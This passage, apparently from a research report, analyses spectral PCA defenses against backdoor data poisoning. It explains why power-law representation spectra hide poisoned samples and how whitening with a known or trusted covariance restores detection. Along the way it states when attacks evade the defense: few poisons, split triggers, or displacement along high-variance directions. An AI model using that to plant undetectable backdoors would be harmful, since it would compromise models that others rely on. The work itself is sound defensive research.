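*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) reports the measurements closest to the poisoning experiments. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu followed the covariance of CIFAR-10 through the layers of three kinds of network and fitted a power law to eigenvalues 11 to 200 at each layer. The images themselves have an exponent of 1.35. After training, the last layer has an exponent of 1.40 in a 20-layer ResNet, 1.46 in a plainer convolutional network and 1.53 in a fully connected one. The fits have an R² of at least 0.97 at every layer.

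*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the same power-law form to the covariance of activations in transformer language models and reports similar exponents, about 1.2 to 1.3. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) also describes the activations of feed-forward blocks with a power law, cut off at the layer's width.

An exponent of 1.3 means strong anisotropy. In 768 dimensions, the first direction would hold 29% of the variance and the first 115 would hold 90%. But *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measured the features of DINOv2-B, an image model with 768-dimensional outputs, on 100,000 ImageNet pictures and found that they needed 563 directions to reach 90% of the variance. These features had gone through two normalization steps, which may explain some of the difference, but a defender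 should still measure the spectrum instead of assuming a power law.

A power law only summarizes a spectrum, even when it fits well. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) finds that the quality of the fit varies between layers and is more informative about a layer's usefulness than the exponent is. Bumps, kinks and plateaus in the spectrum cause the poor fits. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compared power laws with other distributions for the weight eigenvalues of pretrained models including GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. The tests were mostly inconclusive and rarely favored the power law. The paper tested weights, not representations, but any spectrum that looks straight on logarithmic axes may still not follow a power law.

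The CIFAR-10 exponents also don't match what the PCA defense uses, because they describe the whole dataset, including the spread of the class means, while the defense examines one label at a time. *From Geometry to Generalization* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) models the spread of the class means and the variation within classes with separate power laws, whose exponents can differ. An exponent near 1.4 is a plausible guess for a single CIFAR-10 class.

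### Where the power law comes from

Natural images have power-law covariances before any network processes them, so the simplest explanation is inheritance. Paquette and colleagues proved this for one layer with random Gaussian weights. Suppose the input is Gaussian with eigenvalues of order j^(−a), where a > 1, and the activation function is a polynomial of degree p. Then for nearly all ranks the eigenvalues of the output are of order

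(log^(p−1)(j + 1)/j)^a.

The output spectrum has the same exponent as the input spectrum, with a logarithmic factor that comes from counting pairs of inputs. Squaring a weighted sum of inputs produces products of pairs, and the product of inputs s and t has variance of order (st)^(−a). The number of pairs with st ≤ X grows as X log X, while the number of single inputs with s ≤ X grows only as X. The output therefore has more large eigenvalues than the input, and its spectrum falls a little more slowly.

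The correction is large enough to matter at realistic sizes. For inputs with exponent 1.31, Paquette and colleagues fitted the output of a single polynomial layer over ranks 11 to 200 and got exponents between 1.06 and 1.17. A difference of 0.2 between two measured exponents is therefore weak evidence of a different underlying law.

For text, *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has frequency of order k^(−a). If every token has an embedding vector v_k of length 1, the second-moment matrix of the embeddings is the sum of p_k v_k v_kᵀ, where p_k is the token's frequency. If the vectors were all perpendicular to each other, the eigenvalues would be the token frequencies. But a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the embedding has dimensions, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular,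 and the argument is most convincing for the most common tokens. The argument also applies only to the network's input.

Training then changes the exponent. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, calculate this change exactly for a very wide two-layer linear network. Along direction j, the input has variance j^(−a) and the target function has squared strength j^(−b). Each eigenvalue of the hidden representation is the sum of an inherited part and a learned part. Early in training, the learned weights along direction j grow in proportion to the input variance times the target's strength. The learned part is the square of these weights times the input variance, so it falls as j^(−(3a+b)). Once a direction is fully learned, the speed of learning no longer matters and the exponent drops to a + b, or to a + b/2 if both layers have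 changed substantially. If the weights hardly move, the exponent stays at a.

The evidence for this is mixed. The theory fits the CIFAR-10 networks, whose trained last layers have slightly steeper spectra than the images. But *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that the exponent decreases as a transformer trains, whereas the theory predicts a final value at or above the initial one. Transformers are nonlinear, and their targets need not line up with the principal directions of the input. Nakamuta and Teramae also cite recordings from mouse visual cortex in which the power law persists when the images shown have been whitened, so inheritance can't be the whole explanation.

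### Why a power law has no fixed gap

Bai and Yao's theory requires the largest eigenvalue to stay bounded and the spikes to keep a fixed distance from the other eigenvalues, whose limiting distribution is H. To apply the theory to a power law, we have to choose how to scale the eigenvalues as d grows, and the answer depends on this choice.

Suppose first that the largest eigenvalue stays at 1. Nearly all the others then shrink toward 0, so H is a point mass at 0 and ψ′(ℓ) = 1 for every positive ℓ. Every eigenvalue of fixed rank therefore counts as a distant spike, and there is no threshold.

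Now suppose the average eigenvalue stays at 1. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (Fleig, 2026) shows that the largest eigenvalue then grows without bound for every a > 0. For a < 1, H becomes a Pareto distribution, which extends without a gap from 1 − a to infinity. No eigenvalue in the power law lies outside this range, so none of them counts as a spike in the theory, even though the same data has unlimited outliers under the other scaling.

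In a power-law spectrum, the eigenvalues after the first few remain very unequal relative to their average, so isotropic noise approximates them poorly. Huang and colleagues use this approximation for embeddings, keeping the first few eigenvalues as spikes and replacing the rest with their average. They justify it by proving that the tail and the constant spectrum that replaces it have the same limit, but this is true because both shrink to zero.

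Suppose clean data in 512 dimensions has eigenvalues 1/j, there are 5,125 samples, and everything from rank 23 down is treated as noise. The noise eigenvalues average 0.0064, which gives an isotropic threshold of 0.0084. A poison with eigenvalue 0.01 is above this threshold and would appear detectable, even though 99 clean eigenvalues are larger and most of them are too close together to separate from one another.

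### An estimate of the number of natural outliers

It is better to avoid the limit and put the actual list of eigenvalues into the derivative of ψ, as Ding and Pu and colleagues do. The average over H becomes a sum, and the dimension cancels:

ψ′(ℓ) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_j ℓ_j²/(ℓ − ℓ_j)².

Consider a point midway in rank between the k-th and the next clean eigenvalue, so that ℓ = (k + ½)^(−a). The nearby eigenvalues are m ranks away, where m = ±½, ±3/2, ±5/2 and so on. For k much larger than m, each is about ℓ(1 − am/k), so

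ℓ_j/(ℓ − ℓ_j) ≈ k/(am).

We need the sum of the squares of these terms. The sum of 1/m² over all the values of m is π², and eigenvalues far from rank k contribute very little, so

ψ′(ℓ) ≈ 1 − π²k²/(a²n).

This is positive for k < a√n/π. Roughly the first a√n/π clean eigenvalues therefore each stand alone, with an empty interval on either side, and the rest merge into a continuous bulk. The isolated eigenvalues are natural outliers, and an analyst who assumed isotropic data would mistake every one of them for a planted signal.

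Four times as many samples produce twice as many natural outliers. With 5,125 samples, exponents between 1.2 and 1.53 give between 27 and 35 of them. The dimension doesn't affect the number of natural outliers, provided the dimension is larger than a√n/3.14, because whether a clean eigenvalue is an outlier depends only on its neighbors in rank.

This is an estimate, not a theorem, because the theorems require a spike to stay separated from the other eigenvalues as the dimension grows. In a power law, the relative distance between neighboring eigenvalues is about a/k, which shrinks with rank. Near the boundary, many eigenvalues of similar size interact. Fleig describes this crossover as a collective problem and leaves it open. The estimate also uses the local slope of the spectrum near rank k, so eigenvalues would merge sooner if the spectrum had a plateau there.

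Fleig's model, which generates data from latent features whose variances follow a power law, provides a rough check on the estimate. In a noise-free run with 800 samples, the number of isolated eigenvalues is close to the estimated number.

| Exponent a | Estimate a√n/3.14 for n = 800 | Isolated eigenvalues in Fleig |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 6.8 | 6 |
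| 1 | 9.0 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 13.5 | 13 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 17 |

Some of this agreement is luck, because two differences between Fleig's setup and ours roughly cancel. The true covariance in Fleig's model is itself random, which blurs neighboring eigenvalues and should lower the count. But Fleig counts an eigenvalue as isolated if it falls in a gap of the spectrum computed without it. This requirement is weaker than ours, and using it in our sum would replace π² with π²/3 and raise the estimate to a√n/1.8. The table is therefore better evidence for the growth with a than for the constant.

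Within this approximation, 3.14 is the right constant for a poison. The poison adds an eigenvalue while nearly all the others remain, so the sum is at least π²k²/a². It equals this minimum only when the poison's eigenvalue falls midway between two clean ones.

### A poison in ninth place

Suppose the clean eigenvalues are 1/j in 512 dimensions, and a class contains 5,000 clean samples and 125 poisoned ones with the same covariance. The poisoned mean is 2.05 away from the clean mean along the 50th clean direction, which adds θ = 0.1 to the clean variance of 0.02 there. The distance is 14.5 clean standard deviations, so anyone who knew the direction could separate the two groups without error.

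The poison's population eigenvalue is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. Eight clean eigenvalues, from 1 down to 0.125, are larger, so the poison ranks ninth. With a = 1, the estimate gives 22.8 natural outliers, and evaluating the sum directly gives 22. The poison is also an outlier, because ψ′(0.12) = 0.82 is positive, and its sample eigenvalue is near 0.1205.

The first eigenvector is almost exactly perpendicular to the poison, so the 187 samples that the PCA defense discards would include four or five poisoned ones, about as many as if the samples were removed at random. The poison's eigenvalue would have to exceed 1 to be the largest, which would require poisoning 37% of the class at the same distance between the means.

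In this example the poison is an outlier but not the top one, and the sample covariance still contains information about it. The ninth sample eigenvector has a squared cosine of 0.82 with the true one, and projecting onto it would separate the groups by about nine standard deviations. But the defender has no reason to choose the ninth without knowing the clean spectrum very accurately, because its eigenvalue of 0.12 falls between neighboring clean eigenvalues of 0.125 and 0.111.

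A smaller attack produces no outlier. With 25 poisons at the same distance, θ is 0.021 and the population eigenvalue is 0.041, between the 24th and 25th clean ones. ψ′ is −0.17 there, so the poison's sample eigenvalue does not separate from the bulk. The two groups are still 14.5 standard deviations apart along the 50th direction, but no single sample eigenvector reliably estimates that direction, and searching further down the list of eigenvectors doesn't help much.

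Eigenvectors can also mix even when the poison is well above the bulk. The same chance correlations as in isotropic data tilt the sample eigenvector toward each clean direction j, which receives a share of its squared length of about

ℓℓ_j/(n(ℓ − ℓ_j)²).

For the poison at 0.12, the eighth clean direction receives 12% and the ninth 3%, which together make up most of the 18% that the eigenvector loses. If the attacker adds five more poisons, the population eigenvalue rises to 0.1238. This is only 0.0012 below the eighth clean eigenvalue, about half the standard deviation of a sample eigenvalue of this size. The formula for the share then gives a value above 1, which means that the approximation no longer holds and the two sample eigenvectors are more or less arbitrary mixtures of the poison and the eighth clean direction. The slightly stronger attack is therefore harder to isolate, but a defender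 who examined both eigenvectors together could still recover the poison, because the plane they span is much more stable than either eigenvector alone.

### A planted factor in a generative model

The same failure occurs in work unrelated to poisoning. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) tests whether a model that generates images has learned the main hidden factor in its data. The test compares two models trained on separate halves of the data and measures how well the leading principal components agree. For isotropic data with one planted factor, agreement appears suddenly once there are enough samples, as the BBP threshold predicts, but for photographs of faces it is high from the start and rises smoothly.

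To explain this, they construct data with a power-law variance profile and plant a factor u in the correlations between coordinates. If coordinate i has standard deviation σ_i, the leading eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ, has entries proportional to

σ_i u_i/(λ − σ_i²).

Coordinates with high variance have a larger numerator and a smaller denominator, so the leading component can follow the variance profile and carry little information about u.

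Maillard and Goldt's control experiments are the most convincing evidence. Removing the planted factor from the model did not change the agreement between the two halves' leading components. Neither did scrambling the phases of the photographs' Fourier coefficients, which destroys the correlations between coefficients but keeps the power law. The agreement therefore came from the power law. When Maillard and Goldt divided each Fourier coefficient by its standard deviation before computing the leading component, the sudden transition returned, and it disappeared again in the controls.

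A poison can be even harder to find than this factor. The planted factor in the model contributes most where the variance is already high, which helps it reach the top of the spectrum. A poison displaced along a low-variance direction starts from less variance, so it must add more to reach the top.

### Heavy-tailed samples

"Heavy-tailed" can describe a spectrum or the samples, and either can be heavy-tailed without the other. A Gaussian distribution with covariance eigenvalues 1/j has a heavy-tailed spectrum, yet practically none of its samples fall far outside the ellipsoid described by the covariance. An isotropic distribution has a flat spectrum but may occasionally produce a point very far from the mean.

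Such a point can create a large sample eigenvalue by itself. A sample at distance r from the mean adds about r²/n to the sample variance along its own direction. In the 1/j example, the clean eigenvalues sum to 6.8, so a typical sample is 2.6 from the mean. One clean sample ten times as far out adds 0.133, slightly more than the 125 poisons combined. This is why the theorems of the previous section assume a finite fourth moment. Without it, the largest sample eigenvalue has no finite limit even for isotropic data, as Bai, Silverstein and Yin proved in 1988.

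The kind of outlier can often be identified from the samples' projections onto its eigenvector, but not from its eigenvalue alone. If the cause is one extreme point, that point accounts for nearly all of the excess variance. If the cause is a poison, the excess comes from a group of samples with similar projections. If the outlier comes from the clean covariance, the variance along it is spread over the whole class.

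Both kinds of heavy tail probably occur in real representations. Hayase and colleagues warn that clean data may be heavy-tailed in the lower principal directions, which can distort a covariance estimate when samples are few. More data would reduce the effect of any one point, since its contribution falls as 1/n, but would also produce more natural outliers from the power law, since their number grows with √n.

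### Where the poison lies in real representations

Hayase and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 representations of several poisoned classes before any whitening. In one attack, 250 poisoned pictures each carry one of two triggers, and each trigger is a single altered pixel. The poisoned and clean points are indistinguishable when projected onto the top two principal directions, but they form distinct groups when projected onto the plane that best separates them. The variance in that plane is smaller, as in the cigar-shaped cloud.

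Looking at a few more directions doesn't necessarily help. For an attack with three triggers and 500 poisons, plots of every pair of the first eight principal directions all fail to separate the poisoned data from the clean data. The three triggers split the poison's variance, and the clean variance in the leading directions is larger than the resulting parts. The split is important, because the PCA defense caught 471 of 500 poisons when they all shared one trigger. But the defense can also fail without a split, since it caught none of the poisons when only 125 shared one trigger.

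With three triggers and 250 poisons, the PCA defense also removed none, although removing the same number of samples at random would have caught about 18. The poisoned points must therefore be closer to the center along the top eigenvector than clean points. This departure from the assumption of equal covariances favors the attacker, because the defense is more likely to discard clean samples than poisoned ones, which raises the share of poison in the remaining data.

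These plots don't show whether the poison is an outlier further down the spectrum or part of the bulk. In a test with only 31 poisons and two triggers, Hayase and colleagues had to keep at least 85 principal directions for their defense to work well. If the exponent within the class is about 1.4, the natural outliers end near rank 32, so a signal that requires 85 directions most likely lies in the bulk. Checking the principal components one at a time would probably fail against attacks this weak, however many the defender examined.

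## Whitening with a covariance known or measured on trusted data

The position of a poison's eigenvalue in the spectrum depends mostly on the clean eigenvalues around it. A defender who knows the clean covariance Σ_c can remove that dependence by whitening, which multiplies every centered representation by Σ_c^(−1/2). This matrix has the same eigenvectors as Σ_c but replaces each eigenvalue ℓ_j with 1/√ℓ_j. Whitening therefore divides each coordinate along a principal axis of the clean data by the clean standard deviation along that axis, so the clean data has variance 1 in every direction.

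### The algebra of exact whitening

If the clean and poisoned groups have the same covariance, the mixture has covariance Σ_c + ρ(1 − ρ)ΔΔᵀ. Whitening multiplies this matrix by Σ_c^(−1/2) on both sides, which gives

I + ρ(1 − ρ)δδᵀ, where δ = Σ_c^(−1/2)Δ.

All the eigenvalues are now 1 except a single spike of size 1 + ρ(1 − ρ)s, where

s = |δ|² = ΔᵀΣ_c⁻¹Δ.

The same algebra is standard in radar and sonar, where noise is stronger in some directions than others and engineers want to know whether a signal is present. Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009) start from this algebra in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*. In their terms, the clean data is the noise and the poison is the signal.

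The number s is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means. Along any direction a, the means are aᵀΔ/√(aᵀΣ_c a) clean standard deviations apart. This ratio reaches its maximum, √s, along Σ_c⁻¹Δ, which is Fisher's linear discriminant. Projecting the whitened data onto δ is the same as projecting the original data onto that direction. So the size of the spike after whitening, unlike the raw variance θ, depends on how well a linear rule could separate the two groups.

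For the cigar-shaped cloud, whitening divides the long axis by 10 and leaves the short axis unchanged. The variance becomes 1 along the cigar and 2.71 across it, so the top eigenvector points in the direction of the poison. Removing the 75 highest-scoring points then eliminates all 50 poisoned points, compared with about four without whitening.

With a finite sample, the formulas for isotropic clean data apply again, as Dobriban, Leeb and Singer (2018) point out in *Optimal prediction in the linearly transformed spiked model*. The poison adds variance q = ρ(1 − ρ)s after whitening, and it produces an outlier if q > √y. In terms of the number of poisons k, this condition is roughly ks > √(dn).

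Whitening also gives the defender a fixed edge, (1 + √y)², to compare eigenvalues with. Clean data with a power-law spectrum has dozens of natural outliers before whitening and none afterwards, so any eigenvalue clearly above this isotropic edge needs an explanation. *Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise* (Leeb and Romanov, 2018) counts signals this way, adding a small margin of order n^(−2/3) to the edge to allow for random fluctuations. A defender could use the same count to skip classes that have no outliers, whereas the PCA defense removes samples from every class.

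The assumption of equal covariances matters more after whitening than before. If the poisoned group has covariance Σ_p, the covariance of the whitened mixture gains a term ρ(Σ_c^(−1/2)Σ_pΣ_c^(−1/2) − I). Along a direction where clean data hardly varies, the poisoned variance could easily be 100 times the clean variance, which at ρ = 2.4% would by itself add about 2.4 to an eigenvalue. This probably helps the defender, because it makes the poison visible even where the means coincide.

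Several triggers still produce several spikes after whitening, but the top eigenvector describes only one direction. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) combines many directions into one score. They found that this works especially well when the clean data is nearly isotropic or has been whitened.

### The two earlier examples after whitening

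In the 1/j spectrum, 125 poisons among 5,125 samples added θ = 0.1 along a direction of clean variance 0.02, and their eigenvalue ranked ninth. Whitening divides by the clean variance, so q = 0.1/0.02 = 5 and the spike is 1 + q = 6. With y = 0.1, the poisons' sample eigenvalue is now near 6.12, which ranks first and is well above the bulk edge at 1.73.

Whitening also improves the estimate of the direction. The squared cosine between the top sample eigenvector and δ is 0.98, compared with 0.82 for the ninth eigenvector before whitening. When projected onto the top eigenvector, the two groups are about 14.3 standard deviations apart, close to the maximum of 14.5. The 187 samples that the PCA defense would discard now include all 125 poisons.

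Before whitening, the smaller attack, with 25 poisons at the same distance, produced no eigenvalue outside the bulk. After whitening, its spike is 2.04 and its sample eigenvalue is near 2.24, well above the edge at 1.74. Eight poisons would be enough to meet the condition for an outlier.

The two-level spectrum gives a more mixed result. It has 900 clean directions with variance 1 and 100 with variance 10. There are 2,000 samples, and the poison adds θ = 3. If the displacement is along a direction of variance 1, whitening leaves that direction unchanged and shrinks the directions with variance 10. The spike is then 4, its sample eigenvalue is near 4.67, and the bulk ends at 2.91. The poison now produces the largest eigenvalue, whereas 100 clean eigenvalues were larger before whitening.

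If the displacement is along a direction of variance 10, whitening divides both the clean variance and the poison's added variance in that direction by 10. The resulting spike is 1.3, below the threshold of 1.71, so there is no outlier eigenvalue and the top eigenvector is asymptotically perpendicular to the poison. Before whitening, the squared cosine between the top eigenvector and the poison direction was 0.37, so a detector that scored samples along that eigenvector would have used a direction partly aligned with the poison.

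Displacements that mix the two kinds of direction are mostly easier to find after whitening. If half of the displacement's squared length is in the variance-10 directions, the unwhitened covariance has two spikes, and neither reaches the top. The whitened covariance has one spike, at 2.65, with a sample eigenvalue near 3.45. At θ = 3, whitening produces an outlier unless more than 85% of the squared length is in the variance-10 directions, while the PCA defense works only if at least 68% is.

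### When whitening makes detection harder

Whitening hurts detection in the high-variance case because of the other 900 directions. Before whitening, their variance is low, so a poison along a variance-10 direction has to stand out almost only from the 100 directions with the same variance. The aspect ratio for those 100 is 100/2,000 = 0.05, so the poison has to add √0.05 = 22% to the variance to be detected. Whitening gives all 1,000 directions equal variance, which raises the aspect ratio to 0.5 and the required increase to 71%.

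We can turn this into a rule for a poison along a clean eigenvector of variance t. Let ℓ₊ be the largest value at which ψ′ is zero, which is 12.24 in the two-level spectrum. The poison produces the top eigenvalue without whitening if t + θ > ℓ₊, and with whitening if θ > t√y. Whitening therefore has the lower requirement when

t(1 + √y) < ℓ₊.

In the two-level spectrum this means t below 7.2. For the 1/j spectrum, the largest clean eigenvalue is 1 and is well separated from the rest, so ℓ₊ is close to 1 and whitening has the lower requirement along every clean direction except the first. With an exponent above 1, the leading eigenvalues are even further apart, so the exception would again be at most the first direction or so. Whitening is therefore probably the better choice for real representations, unless the attacker moves the poison along the main axis of clean variation.

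Leeb and Romanov prove a general result for displacements in a uniformly random direction. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the largest eigenvalue of the signal's sample covariance divided by the largest eigenvalue of the noise's, and show that whitening multiplies it by at least

φ = (average of ℓ_j) × (average of 1/ℓ_j).

This product is 1 if all the clean eigenvalues are equal, and it exceeds 1 otherwise. It is 1.7 for the two-level spectrum and 3.4 for the 1/j spectrum with 512 dimensions. The bound is loose for the two-level spectrum, where the actual gain is 4.8. If the clean covariance has finitely many distinct eigenvalues, each with a fixed share of the dimensions, whitening also provably gives a better estimate of the displacement's direction.

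A backdoor's direction isn't random, and the low-variance directions that Hayase and colleagues observed suggest that whitening typically gives a larger gain than it would for a random direction.

### Weightings that do better than whitening

Whitening is not the best possible rescaling even when the defender knows Σ_c exactly. Zhang and Mondelli (2024), in *Matrix Denoising with Doubly Heteroscedastic Noise*, calculate the weakest signal that any method could detect when the noise is Gaussian with a known covariance and the signal's direction is random. Let A₁ be the average of 1/t over the clean eigenvalues t, and A₂ the average of 1/t². For independent samples, their condition translates into

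θ > √y/√A₂,

while whitening requires

θ > √y/A₁.

Since A₂ is at least A₁², the optimal method needs less signal unless all the clean eigenvalues are equal.

Whitening falls short because it equalizes the noise without taking account of where the signal is likely to be. If the displacement is random in the original coordinates, each coordinate has the same expected square. Whitening divides this by t, so most of the whitened displacement is in the directions where clean data varied least. A method that gives those directions extra weight will do better. Zhang and Mondelli's estimator does this by dividing the coordinate along a clean direction of variance t by

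√(t(t + κ))

instead of √t. For independent samples, their formula for κ simplifies to θ/y. If the signal is strong, κ is much larger than every t and the extra factor is nearly constant, so the method reduces to ordinary whitening. If the signal is weak, the method divides by something closer to t and suppresses the high-variance directions further.

The optimal method's advantage over whitening is modest for the spectra considered here. In the two-level spectrum, it can detect a random displacement with 4% less added variance than whitening needs. For a power law with many dimensions, the ratio of the optimal threshold to the whitening threshold is √(2a + 1)/(a + 1), so the optimal method needs 13% less added variance for a = 1 and 19% less for a = 1.4. These power-law figures are only a guide, because the theorem assumes a bounded spectrum. In simulations with 4,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions,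 Zhang and Mondelli's estimator was clearly better than whitening for weak signals, and the two performed similarly as the signal grew.

Applying this to poison requires caution for two reasons. First, the extra weighting relies on the direction being random, and it would make poison along high-variance directions even harder to find than whitening does. Second, the proof that no method can succeed below the threshold assumes that the signal's strength follows a Gaussian distribution across samples. A sample is either poisoned or not, and a method that uses this might find poison below the threshold. The estimator's guarantee covers a two-valued signal, subject to a technical condition that Zhang and Mondelli could check only numerically.

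### Whitening with trusted samples

In practice, nobody knows Σ_c. The simplest substitute is a set of m samples that the defender trusts to be clean, passed through the same trained network. Let S_m be their sample covariance and S_n the sample covariance of the n suspect samples. Whitening the suspect data with S_m^(−1/2) gives a covariance with the same eigenvalues as

F = S_m⁻¹S_n.

Statisticians call this a Fisher matrix, or F-matrix, because in one dimension it is the ratio of two sample variances that Fisher's F-test uses. If the two true covariances differ only by extra variance in a few directions, it is a spiked F-matrix.

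The clean spectrum cancels in F. The trusted samples have the form Σ_c^(1/2)z, so S_m equals Σ_c^(1/2)S′Σ_c^(1/2), where S′ is the sample covariance of the isotropic vectors z. The factors Σ_c^(1/2) cancel against those in S_n. The eigenvalues of F without a signal therefore don't depend on Σ_c, as Gavish, Leeb and Romanov (2022) point out in *Matrix Denoising with Partial Noise Statistics*. The exponent of the power law no longer matters, and the only remaining quantities are d, n, m and the poison's added variance q.

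But the estimation error in S_m remains after whitening. If a direction has less variance in the trusted samples than in the clean distribution, whitening with S_m amplifies it too much, so the clean part of the suspect data is not isotropic. The same errors distort the poison's displacement, which becomes S_m^(−1/2)Δ. Gavish and colleagues note that the signal and the noise are statistically dependent because both contain S_m, so the whitened data doesn't follow the usual generalized spiked model.

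We can still compute the eigenvalues in two stages. The poison here has spike ℓ = 1 + q = 6 in d = 512 dimensions, with n = 5,125 suspect samples and m = 1,024 trusted ones. The aspect ratios are y = d/n = 0.1 and y′ = d/m = 0.5.

For the first stage, imagine unlimited suspect data, so that S_n equals the true covariance Σ of the mixture. The eigenvalues of S_m⁻¹Σ are the reciprocals of those of Σ^(−1/2)S_mΣ^(−1/2). That matrix is an ordinary sample covariance of m samples, with population eigenvalues of 1 except for a single spike at 1/ℓ. Baik and Silverstein's formula also holds for spikes below 1, provided they are below 1 − √y′. It moves the spike from 1/6 to

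1/6 + 0.5 × (1/6)/(1/6 − 1) = 1/15.

Taking reciprocals again gives an eigenvalue of 15 for the poison. The clean eigenvalues, which exact whitening would have set to 1, range from 0.34 to 11.66.

The second stage accounts for the finite number of suspect samples. Once the trusted samples are fixed, the suspect data has a fixed population covariance with the eigenvalues just found, so we can apply Bai and Yao's function ψ. The average in ψ is 1/(ℓ − 1), so the poison's sample eigenvalue is 15 × (1 + y/5) = 15.3. The upper edge of the bulk rises from 11.66 to 12.13.

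In general, the sample eigenvalue of the poison converges to

ℓ(ℓ − 1 + y)/((1 − y′)ℓ − 1)

if

ℓ > (1 + √(y + y′ − yy′))/(1 − y′),

and otherwise to the edge of the bulk, which is the square of this threshold. Wang and Yao (2015) prove this in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application* without assuming Gaussian data. Nadakuditi and Silverstein had found the same threshold in a less convenient form. When y′ goes to 0 it returns to 1 + √y. *Limiting laws for extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices* (2020) extends the theory to a number of spikes that grows with the dimension, which would be the relevant case for an attacker with very many triggers.

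Nadakuditi and Silverstein tested the threshold by simulation with 320 dimensions, 960 noise-only samples and a varying number of samples that might contain a signal. With 160 samples that might contain a signal, the threshold for a spike is 3.44. It would be 2.41 if the noise covariance were known. Their test detected signals reliably above the predicted threshold. Well below it, the detection rate was close to the 1% false-alarm rate.

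### The number of trusted samples

In the example with 1,024 trusted samples, the threshold for the spike rises from 1.32 to 3.48, so the variance the poison must add rises from 0.32 to 2.48. This is nearly eight times as much, even though there are twice as many trusted samples as dimensions. The table shows how this loss depends on m. The last column gives the smallest number of poisons that would produce an outlier if they were 14.5 clean standard deviations away, as in the 1/j example.

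| Trusted samples m | Threshold for the spike | Edge of the bulk | Sample eigenvalue of a spike at 6 | Fewest poisons for an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ_c known exactly | 1.32 | 1.73 | 6.12 | 8 |
| 51,200 | 1.34 | 1.80 | 6.19 | 9 |
| 5,120 | 1.60 | 2.55 | 6.95 | 15 |
| 2,048 | 2.09 | 4.38 | 8.74 | 27 |
| 1,024 | 3.48 | 12.13 | 15.30 | 61 |
| 640 | 9.53 | 90.8 | 90.8 (no outlier) | 222 |

A defender with 1,024 trusted samples would still find the attack with 125 poisons but would miss the one with 25. The scores would also be less accurate. Gavish and colleagues give the limiting correlation between each sample's true signal and its score along the top whitened direction. For 125 poisons, the squared correlation falls from 0.83 with the exact covariance to 0.58 with 1,024 trusted samples. The distance between the clean and poisoned groups along that direction falls from about 14.3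 standard deviations to 7.5, which is still enough to separate them almost perfectly.

More suspect data can't make up for a shortage of trusted data. With unlimited suspect samples and the same share of poison, the threshold is 1/(1 − √y′), which in this example is 3.41 instead of 3.48, so almost all of the loss comes from S_m. Leeb and Romanov require d/m to go to zero for a sample covariance to be as good as the true one. Judging by the table, in practice that takes about 100 trusted samples per dimension.

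This is far more than anyone is likely to have for a wide hidden layer. Suppose a defender had a second, trusted set of 5,000 pictures for the poisoned CIFAR-10 class, whose representations have 4,096 dimensions. The 250 poisons would then have to be 14.8 clean standard deviations away to produce an outlier, compared with 4.4 if the defender knew the covariance. A defender with that many trusted pictures could instead train on them and discard the suspect ones.

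With too few trusted samples, whitening can be worse than not whitening. In the two-level spectrum, the poison along a variance-1 direction has a spike of 4 after exact whitening. When the covariance is estimated, it takes about 1,900 trusted samples to keep that spike an outlier, almost as many as the 2,000 suspect samples. With fewer, whitening removes an outlier that was visible in the gap of the original spectrum, though the PCA defense would not have found it there. Gavish and colleagues likewise claim that their advantage over methods that don't whiten requires enough noise-only samples. They found the advantage greatest in high dimensions with very unequal noise.

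The trusted samples also have to come from the same distribution as the clean part of the suspect data. If their variance along some direction is half that of the clean suspect data, perhaps because they come from a narrower source, the whitened suspect data has variance 2 there instead of 1, which creates a spike without any poison. Even samples from the same source can differ in a subtler way if the network trained on the suspect samples but not the trusted ones, because networks often represent training examples somewhat differently from new ones. The theory above doesn't account for this difference, which could plausibly cause false alarms in directions where clean data hardly varies.

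### Fewer trusted samples than dimensions

As m falls toward d, 1 − y′ goes to zero and the threshold grows without limit. When m < d, the matrix S_m has no inverse, because the trusted samples span at most m dimensions. Their variance in the remaining directions is zero, so no finite rescaling can whiten those directions. The theorems on F-matrices used here all assume m > d, and Nadakuditi and Silverstein called the singular case an important open problem in 2009.

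A pseudo-inverse avoids this by ignoring the directions that the trusted samples don't span, but it also discards any part of the poison that lies in those directions. If the clean spectrum follows a power law, the trusted samples mostly span the high-variance directions, so a poison displaced along a low-variance direction could lose most of its signal.

Shrinkage is usually a better choice. Its simplest form adds a positive constant κ to every eigenvalue of S_m and whitens with (S_m + κI)^(−1/2), which exists for any m. Directions with variance well above κ end up with variance near 1, while those with variance well below κ keep their relative variances instead of being magnified. This limits the damage from directions whose variance the trusted samples underestimate, but leaves the clean data somewhat anisotropic.

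If we ignore sampling error, the 1/j example shows how large κ can be. The 50th direction has variance 0.02 from clean data and 0.1 from the poison, so after this partial whitening its variance is 0.12/(0.02 + κ). The largest clean eigenvalue becomes 1/(1 + κ). With κ = 0.02 these are 3.0 and 0.98, so the poison's direction has the largest variance. This holds until κ reaches about 0.11, more than five times the clean variance in that direction. The defender can therefore move this poison from ninth place to first without knowing the small eigenvalues accurately. For a weaker poison, κ must be smaller; with 25 poisons, it can be at most 0.02.

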